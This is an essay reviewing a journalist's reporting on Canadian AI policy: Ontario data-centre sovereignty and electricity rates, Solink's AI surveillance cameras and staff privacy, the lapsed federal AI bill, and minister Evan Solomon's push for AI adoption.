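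Ford's main defence was sovereignty. He argued that Ontario could either have its own data centres or let President Trump run over it. Data centres built in Ontario are subject to local planning and power rules, but American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Control of the data therefore depends on ownership as well as location.

The Government of Ontario (2026) also promised that AI adoption would bring $122 billion in economic growth and more than 17,000 jobs a year. Those forecasts cover AI use across the economy, so they don't show how many people a data centre in Oakville would employ, and a company in Ontario can use AI that runs elsewhere. On 30 November, Reevely's colleague Catherine McIntyre reported that the province's data centres would pay higher electricity rates under a new rule.

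Reevely had also been one of six reporters on *We found every data centre in Canada*, and in May he had written a briefing on a Utah county's approval of a project by the investor Kevin O'Leary.

### Cameras, privacy and the AI minister

On 29 October, The Logic published his briefing on Solink, an Ottawa company that had raised US$100 million to expand its AI-driven surveillance camera platform. Solink says its software connects security footage with sales records so that restaurants, shops and financial institutions can search the two together. A manager could look up a refund, for instance, and watch what happened at the till. SecurityInfoWatch lists a newer feature that lets customers set up alerts by describing in ordinary language what they want to know about.

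The company sells this as a way to cut theft and save time. Software can watch all of the video, so an employer no longer needs a reason to go through hours of footage of workers and shoppers. That raises questions about what those people are entitled to know, and whether a business that installed cameras to catch thieves may use them to assess its staff.

In 2022, François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, told reporters that Canada's privacy laws were 20 years old. He was promoting a bill that would have replaced them and created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. *Champagne calls for Parliament to move forward with privacy legislation* (Hemmadi, 2022) covered his remarks. A year later, *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported critics' view that the AI act was too narrow and its enforcement too weak. The bill died when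 Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Reevely came closest to this debate in *AI adoption is just as important as AI sovereignty, Solomon says* (2025), his report from The Logic's summit in Toronto on 3 November 2025, where Evan Solomon, the AI minister, spoke. Although the headline gives adoption and sovereignty equal weight, Solomon put adoption first in the text. He didn't want Canada to be "a farm team for the U.S.", but thought it more important that Canadians start using AI tools.

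Solomon argued that people would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it, and acknowledged "genuine concerns about AI running out of control" and about jobs. Reevely paired this with Solomon's earlier complaint that the Trudeau government had focused too much on risk. He also noted that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field in Canada, regularly warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He didn't explain their reasons or mention the federal AI Safety Institute.

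The article's most useful evidence came from another event, an Ottawa conference where Dominic Rochon, the federal government's chief information officer, had said that caution was slowing the government's own use of AI. Rochon accepted that tools can be biased and models can produce falsehoods, but thought the many rules and guidelines had "put a bit of a chill on people". He was well placed to see the delay, though the article gives no example of a worthwhile project that the rules had stopped. Solomon said the government would use AI to process some of the more than 11,000 responses to its public survey on the new AI strategy.
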